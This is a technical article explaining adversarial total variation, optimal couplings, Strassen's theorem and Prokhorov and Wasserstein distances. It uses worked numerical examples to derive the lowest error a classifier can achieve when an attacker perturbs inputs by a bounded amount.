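# Adversarial total variation: measuring how far apart two distributions are when samples may be moved by up to epsilon

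## Total variation, couplings and error under attack

Adversarial total variation measures how far apart two probability distributions are, ignoring differences in position up to a fixed distance. Machine learning researchers use it to calculate the lowest error rate a classifier can achieve when someone tampers with its inputs.

Suppose that points of class 0 fall uniformly between 0 and 1 on a line, and points of class 1 fall uniformly between 0.8 and 1.8. A classifier receives a point and has to name its class. Between 0.8 and 1 both classes are equally common, so some errors there are unavoidable. Now suppose an attacker, who knows the point's class and the classifier's rule, can shift the point by up to 0.1 before the classifier receives it. A class 0 point at 0.75 can be moved to 0.85 and a class 1 point at 1.05 can be moved to 0.95, so the region where the classes can be confused grows.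 The adversarial total variation determines the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under this attack, and it depends only on the two distributions and the maximum shift.

### Total variation

The ordinary total variation distance takes no account of position. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = supremum over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

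The value is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Some texts use a different scale. *An introduction to Coupling* (2025), for example, puts a factor of 2 in front of the supremum, so its values run from 0 to 2 and a reader must halve them before using the formulas below.

Suppose P gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The event {1} has probability 0.5 under P and 0.2 under Q, a gap of 0.3, and its complement {2, 3} has the same gap in the other direction. None of the other six events has a gap above 0.2, so TV = 0.3. With finitely many outcomes, TV is also half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities, which *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) takes as the definition. Here that is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.

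The second definition uses couplings. A coupling of P and Q, also called a transport plan, is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X taken alone has distribution P and Y taken alone has distribution Q. Any two distributions have many couplings. One draws X and Y independently, and in the example this gives two different outcomes with probability 0.7. Total variation is the smallest mismatch that any coupling achieves:

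TV(P, Q) = minimum over all couplings of Pr(X ≠ Y)

To find the minimum, put as much probability as possible on pairs that agree. The pair cannot equal (1, 1) with probability above 0.2, because Q gives outcome 1 no more than that. In general the ceiling for each outcome is the smaller of its two probabilities. The ceilings are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 has to go to pairs that disagree. This coupling reaches all three ceilings:

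| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Total (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| X = 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| X = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total (Q) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

That the two definitions give the same number is no accident of the example. For any event A and any coupling,

P(A) − Q(A) = Pr(X ∈ A) − Pr(Y ∈ A) ≤ Pr(X ∈ A and Y ∉ A) ≤ Pr(X ≠ Y),

so the gap on an event can never exceed the mismatch of a coupling. The construction with the ceilings then closes the distance between them. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) proves the result for any two distributions on the real line, including the existence of a coupling that attains the minimum. The inequality is also useful in practice, since any event gives a lower bound on TV and any coupling gives an upper bound. If someone finds an event and a coupling with the same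 value, that value is the distance.

### The best error without an attacker

Let the two classes be equally likely, with class 0 drawn from P and class 1 from Q. A classifier amounts to a region A in which it answers "1"; everywhere else it answers "0". It errs on class 0 points inside A and on class 1 points outside A, so its error is

½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ (1 − [Q(A) − P(A)]).

The best classifier makes the bracket as large as possible, and the largest value of the bracket is the total variation distance. (The absolute value in the definition makes no difference, because swapping A for its complement reverses the sign.) Hence

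lowest possible error = (1 − TV)/2.

The best classifier does no better than a coin toss when TV = 0 and makes no errors when TV = 1. In the three-outcome example, the lowest error is 0.35. For the two classes on the line, the event "below 0.8" has probability 0.8 under class 0 and zero under class 1. TV is 0.8, and the lowest error is 0.1.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calculates the same minimum error point by point. If η is the probability that a point at a given position belongs to class 1, the best prediction there is the more likely class, which is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). Averaging this probability over all positions gives the minimum error.

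A third derivation of the formula uses couplings, and it is the one that extends to attacks. The best coupling pairs a point X from class 0 with a point Y from class 1 so that the two are equal as often as possible. Whenever X = Y, the classifier gives both points the same label and gets exactly one of them wrong. The error rates on the two classes therefore add up to at least Pr(X = Y) = 1 − TV, so their average is at least (1 − TV)/2.

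### Error under attack

The attack budget ε is the greatest distance by which the attacker may move one sample. A class 0 point is lost as soon as any position within ε of it lies in A, in other words when the point lies in the ε-expansion of A, the set A together with everything within ε of it. With B for the region where the classifier answers "0", and ⊕ ε for expansion, the adversarial error is

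½ P(A ⊕ ε) + ½ Q(B ⊕ ε).

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, give a version of this formula that also covers unequal class frequencies. They also point out a technical flaw in the formula. Expanding a measurable set can produce a set outside the Borel family, the standard collection of sets that have probabilities. Using a slightly larger family of measurable sets fixes this problem, which does not affect the numerical examples here.

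On the line, suppose a classifier answers "1" above 0.9. Without an attacker, it misclassifies the class 0 points between 0.9 and 1 and the class 1 points between 0.8 and 0.9. These are a tenth of each class, so the error is 0.1, the minimum. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can also push class 0 points above 0.8 over the threshold and pull class 1 points below 1.0 back across it. The classifier then misclassifies a fifth of each class, so the adversarial error is 0.2.

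The optimal adversarial error is the lowest adversarial error over all classifiers. At ε = 0, it reduces to the Bayes risk, the lowest error possible without an attacker (Pydi and Jog, 2019, *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*).

Plain total variation does not determine the error when ε is positive. Suppose class 0 is always at 0 and class 1 is always at 0.01. The distributions share no outcome, so TV = 1 and a classifier can be perfect when there is no attack. An attacker with a budget of 0.005 can move every point to 0.005. The classifier then sees the same input every time and errs half the time, whatever its rule. If class 1 were at 1,000 instead, TV would still be 1, but the same attacker could not force any errors. Finite datasets generally have this problem. Two collections of photographs with no image in common have a total variation distance of 1, however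 similar the images are.

Adversarial total variation, TV_r, fixes this by counting paired points as mismatched only when they lie more than a tolerance r apart. It is the smallest probability of a mismatch over all couplings. For the two single points, it is 1 when r is below 0.01 and 0 otherwise. When the attacker can move both classes in an ordinary vector space, the optimal adversarial error is (1 − TV_r)/2 with r = 2ε, because two points can meet halfway. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) uses the same name for a quantity that depends on a single classifier function and adds up how much that function varies within distance ε of the data. That quantity is a penalty term for training, not a distance between distributions.

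### Which label counts after a move

The formula for adversarial error assumes that a moved sample keeps its original label. If a class 0 point is moved deep into the class 1 region and the classifier answers "1", that counts as an error. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls this convention "constant in the ball", because a classifier avoids error only by giving one answer throughout the ball of radius ε around each sample. Under the alternative, "exact in the ball", the classifier errs if its answer at the new position differs from the true label there.

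Suppose points fall uniformly between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, and the classifier has learned this rule exactly. The classifier never errs, at any budget, if we compare its output with the true label at the point's new position. If we use the original label instead, an attacker can cause an error on every point within ε of 0.5, so the error is 2ε, or 0.2 at a budget of 0.1.

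Gourdeau and colleagues describe the difference between the two conventions as one between fidelity to the true rule and sensitivity of the output to corrupted input. Scoring a classifier by the true label at the new position requires labels for points that nobody has collected. The original-label convention needs only the labelled sample, and it still makes sense when the classes overlap and no rule assigns every position a single true label. But it can give the true rule a higher error than a wrong classifier. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows this for strings of random bits whose label is 1 only if certain chosen bits are all 1. With three chosen bits and an attacker who may flip one bit, the true rule has an adversarial error of one half, while a classifier that always answers "0" has an error of one eighth.

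*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls the original-label convention "corrupted instance" and the convention that uses the true label at the new position "error region". The two agree when no move within the budget changes the true label. The paper also lists a third convention, which compares the classifier's answers before and after the move and ignores the truth. Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues both prefer the error-region convention for their own work on learning. It would leave little for a distance between distributions to measure, because wherever a true rule exists, that rule has zero error, however close together the classes lie. Pydi and Jog note in their 2022 paper that under the original-label convention, zero error is possible only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart. From here on, "adversarial error" therefore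 means error measured against the original label.

This convention is less reasonable when the budget is large. In the example with the uniform points, the true rule's error of 2ε passes one half once ε exceeds 0.25, and a classifier that ignores its input then does better. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. They tried to turn one digit into another while changing no pixel by more than the budget, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then asked people to label the results. At a budget of 0.3, people chose a different digit for 21% of the images altered by an automated method and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original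 answer on 87% of test images under any change up to 0.4, but it agreed with the human labels on 12% of the images altered by hand. The images were designed to break the convention, so these percentages are not typical rates, but they show that a budget of 0.4 on MNIST is large enough to turn some digits into others.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that people failed to classify about 10% of the attacked images correctly. Of the 2,629 test images on which the study's best model failed under attack, 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of their labelled class, but an error count by original label still counts all 727 as model errors. These results give some reason for caution about the 2023 thesis's suggestion that attacks are less likely to change the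 class of a photograph than that of a digit, since a boat does not easily become a dog, whereas a three is a few strokes from an eight.

### Transport cost and Wasserstein distances

Couplings also serve to measure how far probability has to travel. Fix a cost c(x, y) for moving one unit of probability from x to y. The optimal transport cost between P and Q is the lowest average cost over all couplings:

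T_c(P, Q) = infimum over couplings of the expected value of c(X, Y)

This is total variation if the cost is 1 when x and y differ and 0 otherwise, and TV_r if the cost is 1 only when they are more than r apart.

If the cost is the distance between x and y raised to a power p ≥ 1, the p-th root of the optimal transport cost is the p-Wasserstein distance, W_p. W_1 is the average distance moved under the optimal plan. Long moves count for more as p grows, and the limit is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, which depends only on the longest move. As Frank puts it informally, Q is within ε of P in this distance if one can produce Q by moving points of P by at most ε.

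In the three-outcome example, with the outcomes at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a good plan moves 0.3 of the probability from 1 to 2 and 0.2 from 2 to 3. This gives W₁ = 0.5, W₂ ≈ 0.71 and W∞ = 1, consistent with the rule that W_p never decreases as p rises. The plan mismatches half of the pairs, compared with 0.3 for the coupling in the table, but that coupling moves 0.2 of the probability from 1 to 3. The plan with the fewest mismatches is therefore different from the plan that minimizes the longest move. Because the plan that minimizes the longest move shifts no probability farther than 1, TV_r is zero at a tolerance of r = 1.

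The choice of p affects which attacks a limit on Wₚ allows. An attacker who moves only one point in a hundred, by a distance of 10, changes the distribution by at most 0.1 in W₁, although the moved points may be unrecognisable. A budget that applies to each sample separately is a limit on W∞.

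## When only one distribution may move

Some attackers can tamper with only one class. Spammers, for example, can disguise their own messages but cannot edit anyone else's mail. Let class 0 have distribution P and class 1 have distribution Q, and suppose the attacker can move each class 0 point by up to r but cannot move class 1 points. The attack turns P into a distribution P′ with W∞(P, P′) ≤ r, and the classifier must tell P′ from Q. This gets harder as the total variation distance between P′ and Q shrinks. The smallest distance the attacker can reach is the adversarial total variation TV_r(P, Q).

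### The definition

Write d(x, y) for the distance between two points. Then

TV_r(P, Q) = infimum over all couplings of Pr(d(X, Y) > r).

The inequality is strict, so a pair exactly r apart counts as matched. Because of this, some coupling attains the infimum in any complete separable metric space. Such spaces include ordinary vector spaces and all finite spaces.

Dohmatob (2020) introduced the name "adversarial total-variation" in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, but statisticians had already studied the quantity as the "perturbed variation". Yu (2019) calls it the optimal excess-cost probability in *Asymptotics for Strassen's Optimal Transport Problem*. Pydi and Jog (2019) write D_ε for the quantity with tolerance 2ε, which is TV_{2ε} in the notation used here.

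Calculations are often easier if we look only at the matched pairs, since it doesn't matter how the remainder is paired. Dohmatob shows that 1 − TV_r is the largest amount of probability we can pair within distance r without using more of either distribution than there is.

The two classes from the start of the report are uniform on [0, 1] and uniform on [0.8, 1.8]. Pairing each class 0 point above 0.8 − r with the class 1 point a distance r to its right matches 0.2 + r of the probability, so TV_r is at most 0.8 − r. Strassen's theorem, below, will confirm that no coupling does better for r up to 0.8.

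### Moving one distribution onto the other

The link between couplings and the one-sided attack is the identity

TV_r(P, Q) = minimum of TV(P′, Q) over all P′ with W∞(P, P′) ≤ r.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove it with two constructions.

The attacker can bring the total variation down to TV_r(P, Q). Let (X, Y) be a coupling that attains the minimum in the definition. Let X′ equal Y when X and Y are within r of each other, and X otherwise, and let P′ be the distribution of X′. No point moves farther than r, so W∞(P, P′) ≤ r. X′ differs from Y only when X and Y are more than r apart, which happens with probability TV_r(P, Q). Since any coupling gives an upper bound on total variation, TV(P′, Q) ≤ TV_r(P, Q).

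The attacker cannot bring the total variation below TV_r(P, Q). Let P′ be any distribution within W∞ distance r of P. There is a plan that turns P into P′ and moves nothing farther than r, and there is a coupling of P′ and Q whose mismatch probability is TV(P′, Q). We draw X′ from P′, then draw X from the plan given X′ and Y from the coupling given X′. The pair (X, Y) is a coupling of P and Q. Since X is within r of X′, X and Y can be more than r apart only when X′ ≠ Y, which has probability TV(P′, Q). Therefore TV_r(P, Q) ≤ TV(P′, Q).

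In the example with r = 0.1, the attacker shifts every class 0 point above 0.7 by 0.1 to the right. Class 0 then covers [0, 0.7] and [0.8, 1.1]. It shares 0.3 of its probability with class 1, so the total variation distance falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

The definition is symmetric in X and Y, so TV_r(P, Q) = TV_r(Q, P), and the minimum is the same whether only P or only Q may move. In the example, the attacker could instead shift class 1 points below 1.1 left by 0.1, which again produces an overlap of 0.3. An attacker with a given budget can therefore do the same damage whichever class he controls, even if one class is spread out and the other is concentrated at a single point.

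The construction moves X all the way to Y and uses no point between them. The identity therefore holds even in spaces without the midpoint property, such as bit strings with distance measured by the number of differing positions, where no string lies halfway between two that differ in one bit. Midpoints matter only when both classes may move and the tolerance doubles to 2ε.

But the attacker must be free to send points from the same position to different places, as an example adapted from Dohmatob shows. Let P put probability 1/3 on each of −r, 0 and r, and let Q put 1/2 on each of −r and r. Sending half of the probability at 0 to the left and half to the right turns P into Q, so TV_r = 0. If all points at one position had to move together, the result would depend on which distribution moves. The best attack on P would send everything at 0 to one side, leaving a total variation distance of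 1/6. The best attack on Q would leave 1/3, because the probability of 1/2 at each of Q's positions would have to move to a single place, where it could match at most 1/3 from P.

Aolaritei and colleagues also describe the identity in terms of single samples. TV_r(P, Q) ≤ ρ holds exactly when one can produce a sample from Q by drawing a sample from P and then either shifting it by at most r or, with probability at most ρ, replacing it with an arbitrary point. They call the shift a local perturbation and the replacement a global one. The shift, the replacement and the choice between them may all depend on the sample drawn.

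### Strassen's theorem

Any coupling gives an upper bound on TV_r. To know that a coupling is the best one, we also need lower bounds, and these come from sets:

TV_r(P, Q) = supremum over closed sets A of [P(A) − Q(A ⊕ r)],

where A ⊕ r is the r-expansion of A. At r = 0 this is the definition of total variation by events. The result goes back to Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, a paper that asks more generally when a joint distribution with prescribed marginals exists.

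It is easy to see that the right-hand side cannot exceed the left. Take any set A and any coupling. If X lies in A and Y is within r of X, then Y lies in A ⊕ r. Hence

P(A) = Pr(X ∈ A) ≤ Pr(Y ∈ A ⊕ r) + Pr(d(X, Y) > r) = Q(A ⊕ r) + Pr(d(X, Y) > r).

In words, if class 0 has more probability in A than class 1 has within r of A, the surplus must be matched with class 1 points more than r away. For the two intervals, let A = [0, 0.8 − r], which has probability 0.8 − r under class 0. The expansion of A stops at 0.8, where class 1 begins, so it has probability zero under class 1. This proves TV_r ≥ 0.8 − r, which matches the coupling found earlier.

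The hard half of the proof is showing that some set always comes arbitrarily close to the value of the best coupling. For finite sets, Koperberg's *Couplings and Matchings* (2024) derives this from Hall's marriage theorem, a 1935 result about pairing off two groups. In the version needed here, each group has N items and only certain pairs may match. One can form at least N − k pairs exactly when every subset U of the first group has at least |U| − k possible partners in the second.

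To apply this, suppose that all the probabilities are multiples of 1/N, and replace each point of probability m/N with m copies of weight 1/N. A copy from P can be matched with a copy from Q if their points are within r. If P(A) never exceeds Q(A ⊕ r) by more than k/N, Hall's condition holds and N − k copies can be matched. Pairing the remaining k arbitrarily gives a coupling with a mismatch of at most k/N. The result extends to other probabilities by approximation.

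In the three-outcome example from the previous section, with N = 10, P has 5, 3 and 2 copies at positions 1, 2 and 3, and Q has 2, 4 and 4. At tolerance 0, P's five copies at position 1 have only two possible partners, so three remain unmatched and TV = 0.3. At tolerance 1, those five can also be matched with Q's four copies at position 2. Every other set of P's copies has enough partners too, so TV₁ = 0.

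Strassen's proof used analytical tools. Dudley extended the theorem in 1968 using Hall's theorem, and Schay (1974), in *Nearest Random Variables with Given Distributions*, gave another proof using the duality theorem of linear programming. Finding the best coupling is a linear program, and its dual is to find the best pair of functions φ and ψ with φ(x) + ψ(y) no greater than the cost of pairing x with y. Here that cost is always 0 or 1, so the functions can be reduced to indicators of two sets, A and the complement of its expansion.

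The set form also gives the error of a classifier directly. If the classifier answers "1" in a region A, an attacker who can move only class 0 causes an error on every class 0 point in A ⊕ r. The adversarial error is

½ P(A ⊕ r) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ (1 − [Q(A) − P(A ⊕ r)]).

By Strassen's theorem and the symmetry of TV_r, the bracket can come as close as we like to TV_r(P, Q) and can never exceed it. So

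optimal adversarial error with one class moving = (1 − TV_r)/2.

The tolerance here equals the attack budget rather than twice the budget. For the two intervals and a budget of 0.1, the lowest error is 0.15, and every threshold between 0.8 and 1.1 achieves it. Raising the threshold within that range reduces errors on class 0 and increases errors on class 1 by the same amount.

Aolaritei and colleagues apply the same inequality to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of candidate answers designed to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. The method gives every candidate a score and keeps those below a cutoff, which it sets using past data. Suppose that the scores of the right answers had distribution P in the past and now have distribution Q, with TV_r(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Taking A to be the scores up to q − r gives

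Pr(new score ≤ q) ≥ Pr(old score ≤ q − r) − ρ,

and Aolaritei and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee is possible. If past scores were uniform between 0 and 1, a cutoff of 0.9 used to capture the right answer 90% of the time. With r = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02 the guarantee drops to 83%.

### How the value depends on the tolerance

Raising r can only turn mismatched pairs into matched ones, so TV_r never increases as r grows. At r = 0 it is the ordinary total variation distance. Pydi and Jog prove that it reaches zero exactly when W∞(P, Q) ≤ r. If TV_r is zero, the coupling that attains the minimum has no pairs more than r apart, so W∞(P, Q) ≤ r. When TV_r is zero, the attacker can make the two classes identical, and no classifier does better than a coin toss.

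The decline need not be smooth. For the two single points in the previous section, it was one sudden drop. For the two intervals, it follows a straight line from 0.8, reaching 0 at r = 0.8, their W∞ distance.

If a function stretches distances by a factor of at most k, it maps any two points within r of each other to points within kr. Applying it to both distributions therefore gives a TV_{kr} no greater than the original TV_r. Aolaritei and colleagues use this to translate shifts in high-dimensional data into shifts in one-dimensional scores.

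For a fixed positive r, TV_r is not a metric, because two different distributions can have TV_r = 0 and the triangle inequality fails. Pydi and Jog show this with three single points, placed here at 0, r and 2r. TV_r is 0 between neighbouring points, which are within the tolerance, and 1 between the first and third, which are too far apart. This example contradicts both Dohmatob, who calls TV_r a metric, and Aolaritei and colleagues, who call it a pseudo-metric. A pseudo-metric normally allows zero distance between different objects but still requires the triangle inequality.

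A weaker inequality does hold if the tolerances add up:

TV_{r+s}(P, U) ≤ TV_r(P, Q) + TV_s(Q, U).

We can prove it by joining the best coupling of P and Q to the best coupling of Q and U, which gives a triple (X, Y, Z). If X and Z are more than r + s apart, then either X and Y are more than r apart or Y and Z are more than s apart. Adding the probabilities of these two events gives the result. For the three points, the left-hand side becomes TV_{2r}, which is 0.

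This inequality shows how much small errors in the data can affect the answer. Suppose that a file stores class 1 after a rounding step that shifts each point by at most s, so that we have Q̂ in place of Q. Then for r ≥ s

TV_{r+s}(P, Q̂) ≤ TV_r(P, Q) ≤ TV_{r−s}(P, Q̂).

Rounding has little effect on TV_r where TV_r changes slowly with r, but it can have a large effect near a sudden drop. If the file instead contains arbitrary errors in 1% of the points, TV_r changes by at most 0.01, by the relaxed inequality with s = 0.

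### Prokhorov and Wasserstein distances

Strassen's paper obtained the coupling form as a new way to define an older distance. Prokhorov had introduced it in 1956, and Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give his definition as the infimum of all r > 0 such that

P(A) ≤ Q(A ⊕ r) + r for every event A.

By Strassen's theorem, this condition is the same as TV_r(P, Q) ≤ r. The Prokhorov distance is therefore the smallest r with TV_r ≤ r, which is where the decreasing curve of TV_r meets the line y = r. For the two intervals, TV_r = 0.8 − r, and solving 0.8 − r = r gives a distance of 0.4.

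Unlike TV_r, the Prokhorov distance is a metric. Its triangle inequality follows from the relaxed one above, since if TV_r(P, Q) ≤ r and TV_s(Q, U) ≤ s, then TV_{r+s}(P, U) ≤ r + s. Gibbs and Su note that the distance is important in theory because, on separable spaces, a sequence of distributions converges weakly (the usual sense of convergence in probability theory) exactly when its Prokhorov distance to the limit goes to zero.

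This distance, written π, is a crude summary when the attack budget is known. TV_r is at least π for r below π and at most π from r = π onwards, so the optimal error with one class moving crosses (1 − π)/2 at r = π. The distance gives no other information about how TV_r varies with r. It also sets a length equal to a probability, so changing the unit of length can change the result by more than a scale factor. Strassen's theorem doesn't require the two to be equal. *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data* (2021) points out that the theorem works for any pair of numbers, one limiting how far a sample moves and the other limiting the probability of exceeding that limit.

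The coupling form has made Prokhorov distances easier to compute with, because it replaces Prokhorov's condition on every event with a limit on Pr(d(X, Y) > r), which is a single linear constraint on a transport plan. *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data* uses this to make a class of optimisation problems with noisy data tractable. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) studies the worst expected loss over all distributions within Prokhorov distance r of a reference distribution. On a compact space, and under a mild continuity condition, this equals the worst expected adversarial loss over all distributions within total variation distance r of the reference, where the adversarial loss at a point is the largest loss within distance r of it. The one-sided identity appears here too, since an adversary replaces a fraction of the samples and then moves each one a limited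 distance.

Wasserstein distances give an upper bound. Take the coupling with the smallest average of d(X, Y)^p. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level is at most its average divided by that level, so

TV_r ≤ Pr(d(X, Y)^p > r^p) ≤ (W_p/r)^p.

Pydi and Jog, and independently Dohmatob, turned this into a lower bound on adversarial error. When only one class may move, the bound becomes ½ (1 − (W_p/r)^p), which gives no information when r ≤ W_p. Pydi and Jog warn that it is often too loose to use in practice, because a few very long moves can make W_p large while hardly affecting TV_r.

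In the other direction, W₁ is at least the area under the curve of TV_r as r runs from 0 upwards. This is because the average distance under any coupling is the area under its curve of Pr(d(X, Y) > r), and that curve never lies below TV_r. In the three-outcome example, TV_r is 0.3 until r = 1 and 0 afterwards, so the area is 0.3, but W₁ = 0.5. W₁ is larger because no single coupling is best at every tolerance.

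### A uniform distribution against a single point

Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let Q put all its probability at 0. Since Y is always 0, only one coupling exists, and all the quantities above follow from it. The distance between X and Y is X itself, which exceeds r with probability 1 − r. So for r between 0 and 1

TV_r = 1 − r.

At r = 0 this gives TV = 1, because a classifier that answers "1" only at the point 0 makes no errors without an attacker. The curve reaches zero at r = 1, so W∞ = 1. The average distance is W₁ = 1/2, which equals the area under the curve because only one coupling is available. The Prokhorov distance is the solution of 1 − r = r, which is also 1/2.

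The two one-sided attacks work differently, but both give a total variation distance of 1 − r. An attacker who controls the uniform class P moves all points in [0, r] to 0, so the altered class has probability r at 0, where Q is. An attacker who controls the single point Q spreads its probability evenly over [0, r], where P has probability r. If this attacker had to choose one fixed destination, the altered class would still be a single point, and its distance from P would be 1.

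In the set form with P and Q exchanged, the set A = {0} gives a difference of 1 − r, because Q gives A probability 1 and P gives the expansion of A probability r. In the original order, the closed sets [r + δ, 1] give 1 − r − δ for small positive δ. No closed set gives exactly 1 − r, because it would have to contain r, and its expansion would then contain 0. The theorem therefore needs a supremum instead of a maximum.

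The table compares the exact values with the Wasserstein bounds for p = 1 and p = 2. In this example W_p^p = 1/(p + 1), so the bounds are 1/(2r) and 1/(3r²). A bound of 1 or more is uninformative.

| Tolerance r | TV_r | Bound from W₁ | Bound from W₂ | Optimal error, one class moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | none | none | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | none | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.375 |
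| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

At r = 0.75, the better bound guarantees only that the error is at least about 0.20, while the true minimum is 0.375. Pydi and Jog use the same pair of distributions with a budget of 0.75 and report an optimal error of 0.375. That figure is correct if the attacker can move only one class. In their general setting, the attacker can move both, so the tolerance is 1.5 and the error is 0.5.

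To extend the example to many dimensions, suppose each class 0 sample consists of n independent uniform coordinates, class 1 is at the origin, and distance is the average difference per coordinate. There is still only one coupling, so TV_r is the probability that the average of n uniform numbers exceeds r. For n = 100 that average is usually close to 1/2, so TV_r is about 0.96 at r = 0.45 and about 0.04 at r = 0.55. With a single coordinate the values were 0.55 and 0.45. Yu proves more generally that, for samples made of n independent coordinates, TV_r tends to 1 as n grows if r is below the optimal transport cost of a single coordinate (here W₁ = 1/2), and to 0 if r is above it. The result assumes a continuity condition that holds for bounded distances.

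## When both classes may move

An attacker who can move both classes can make two points meet between their original positions. With a budget of 0.1, a class 0 point at 0.7 and a class 1 point at 0.9 can both move to 0.8, although neither can reach the other's position. Two papers from 2019 derive the lowest error a classifier can achieve against such an attacker. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, allows almost any rule about which moves are possible. Pydi and Jog consider moves limited by distance, and their proof also shows how to build a good classifier.

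### Pairs of points that can meet

Both results rest on an argument about pairs of points. Let x be a class 0 point and y a class 1 point, and suppose the attacker can move either one to a position z. The classifier has to give z one label. If that label is 0, the attacker can cause an error by moving y to z. If it is 1, the attacker can do so by moving x to z. So the attacker can make any classifier misclassify at least one of the two points.

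Write N(x) for the set of positions to which the attacker can move x. The common-neighbour cost of a pair is

c_N(x, y) = 0 if N(x) and N(y) have a point in common, and 1 otherwise.

Bhagoji and colleagues define the cost of a pair of points, x and y, by moving both to the same place. Each move has cost 0 if the attacker's rules permit it and 1 if they don't, and the cost of the pair is the smallest possible total. This is never more than 1, because a permitted move of x adds 0 and moving y to the same place adds at most 1. They call a pair with cost 0 "adversarially indistinguishable".

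Now take any coupling (X, Y) of the two class distributions P and Q. Whenever the cost is 0, the classifier loses X or Y or both, so

Pr(X is lost) + Pr(Y is lost) ≥ Pr(c_N(X, Y) = 0) = 1 − Pr(c_N(X, Y) = 1).

With equally likely classes, the adversarial error is half the left-hand side. Every coupling therefore gives a lower bound on the error of every classifier, and the coupling with the lowest average cost gives the highest bound. This lowest average cost is the optimal transport cost T_N(P, Q), so no classifier has an adversarial error below (1 − T_N(P, Q))/2.

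Suppose the two classes are uniform on [0, 1] and [0.8, 1.8] and the budget is 0.1. Each class 0 point x above 0.6 can be paired with the class 1 point at x + 0.2, because both can move to x + 0.1. These pairs contain 0.4 of each class, so the adversarial error is at least 0.2. The threshold at 0.9 from the first section has exactly this error, so no classifier can improve on it.

### The exact error

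Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the best bound of this kind is always achievable:

optimal adversarial error = (1 − T_N(P, Q))/2.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, provided the spaces and the attacker's rule N meet certain conditions. The original samples and the altered samples must each come from a complete separable metric space, though the two spaces may differ. Each set N(x) must be closed and nonempty. N must also be upper hemicontinuous, meaning that any open set containing all of N(x) also contains all of N(x′) for every x′ close enough to x. These conditions all hold when N(x) is the closed ball of a fixed radius around x in a finite-dimensional vector space.

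The conditions ensure that if N(x) and N(y) are disjoint, they stay disjoint when x and y shift slightly. The pairs with cost 1 therefore form an open set, so some coupling attains the lowest average cost.

The proof uses the dual of the transport problem. For a given classifier, call a class 0 point safe if the classifier answers "0" everywhere in N(x), and a class 1 point safe if it answers "1" everywhere in N(y). If x and y are both safe, N(x) and N(y) cannot overlap, so the pair has cost 1. Hence, for every pair,

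(1 if x is safe, else 0) + (1 if y is safe, else 0) ≤ 1 + c_N(x, y).

The dual problem places this constraint on a pair of functions, so every classifier gives a candidate solution to the dual. It remains to show that some classifier gives the best one.

With finitely many points, we can construct this classifier from a matching. Suppose each class has n equally likely points, and we match as many class 0 points as possible with class 1 points they can meet. If k class 0 points are left over, then T_N = k/n.

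We start from the k unmatched class 0 points and collect every class 1 point that can meet at least one of them. We then add the class 0 partners of those class 1 points, then any further class 1 points that can meet the partners, and continue until we find no new points. Let U be the collected class 0 points and V the collected class 1 points.

Every point in V has a partner. If one did not, we could follow the chain back from it to an unmatched class 0 point and re-pair the points along the way to get one more match than the maximum. So U consists of the k unmatched points and the partners of the points in V, and has k more points than V.

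The classifier answers "0" at every position that the attacker can reach from U, and "1" everywhere else. It therefore classifies every point in U correctly, wherever the attacker moves it. It also classifies class 1 points outside V correctly, because the attacker cannot move them to any position reachable from U. The classifier can misclassify only the class 0 points outside U and the class 1 points in V, a total of n − k points. Its adversarial error is therefore at most (n − k)/(2n) = (1 − T_N)/2, which equals the lower bound.

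For example, say class 0 has points at 0, 0.5 and 3, class 1 has points at 1, 3.5 and 6, and the attacker can move each point by up to 0.5. Two points can meet if they are at most 1 apart. The class 0 points at 0 and 0.5 can each meet only the class 1 point at 1, so one of them stays unmatched. The class 0 point at 3 can meet the class 1 point at 3.5. The largest matching has two pairs, so T_N = 1/3 and the optimal adversarial error is also 1/3.

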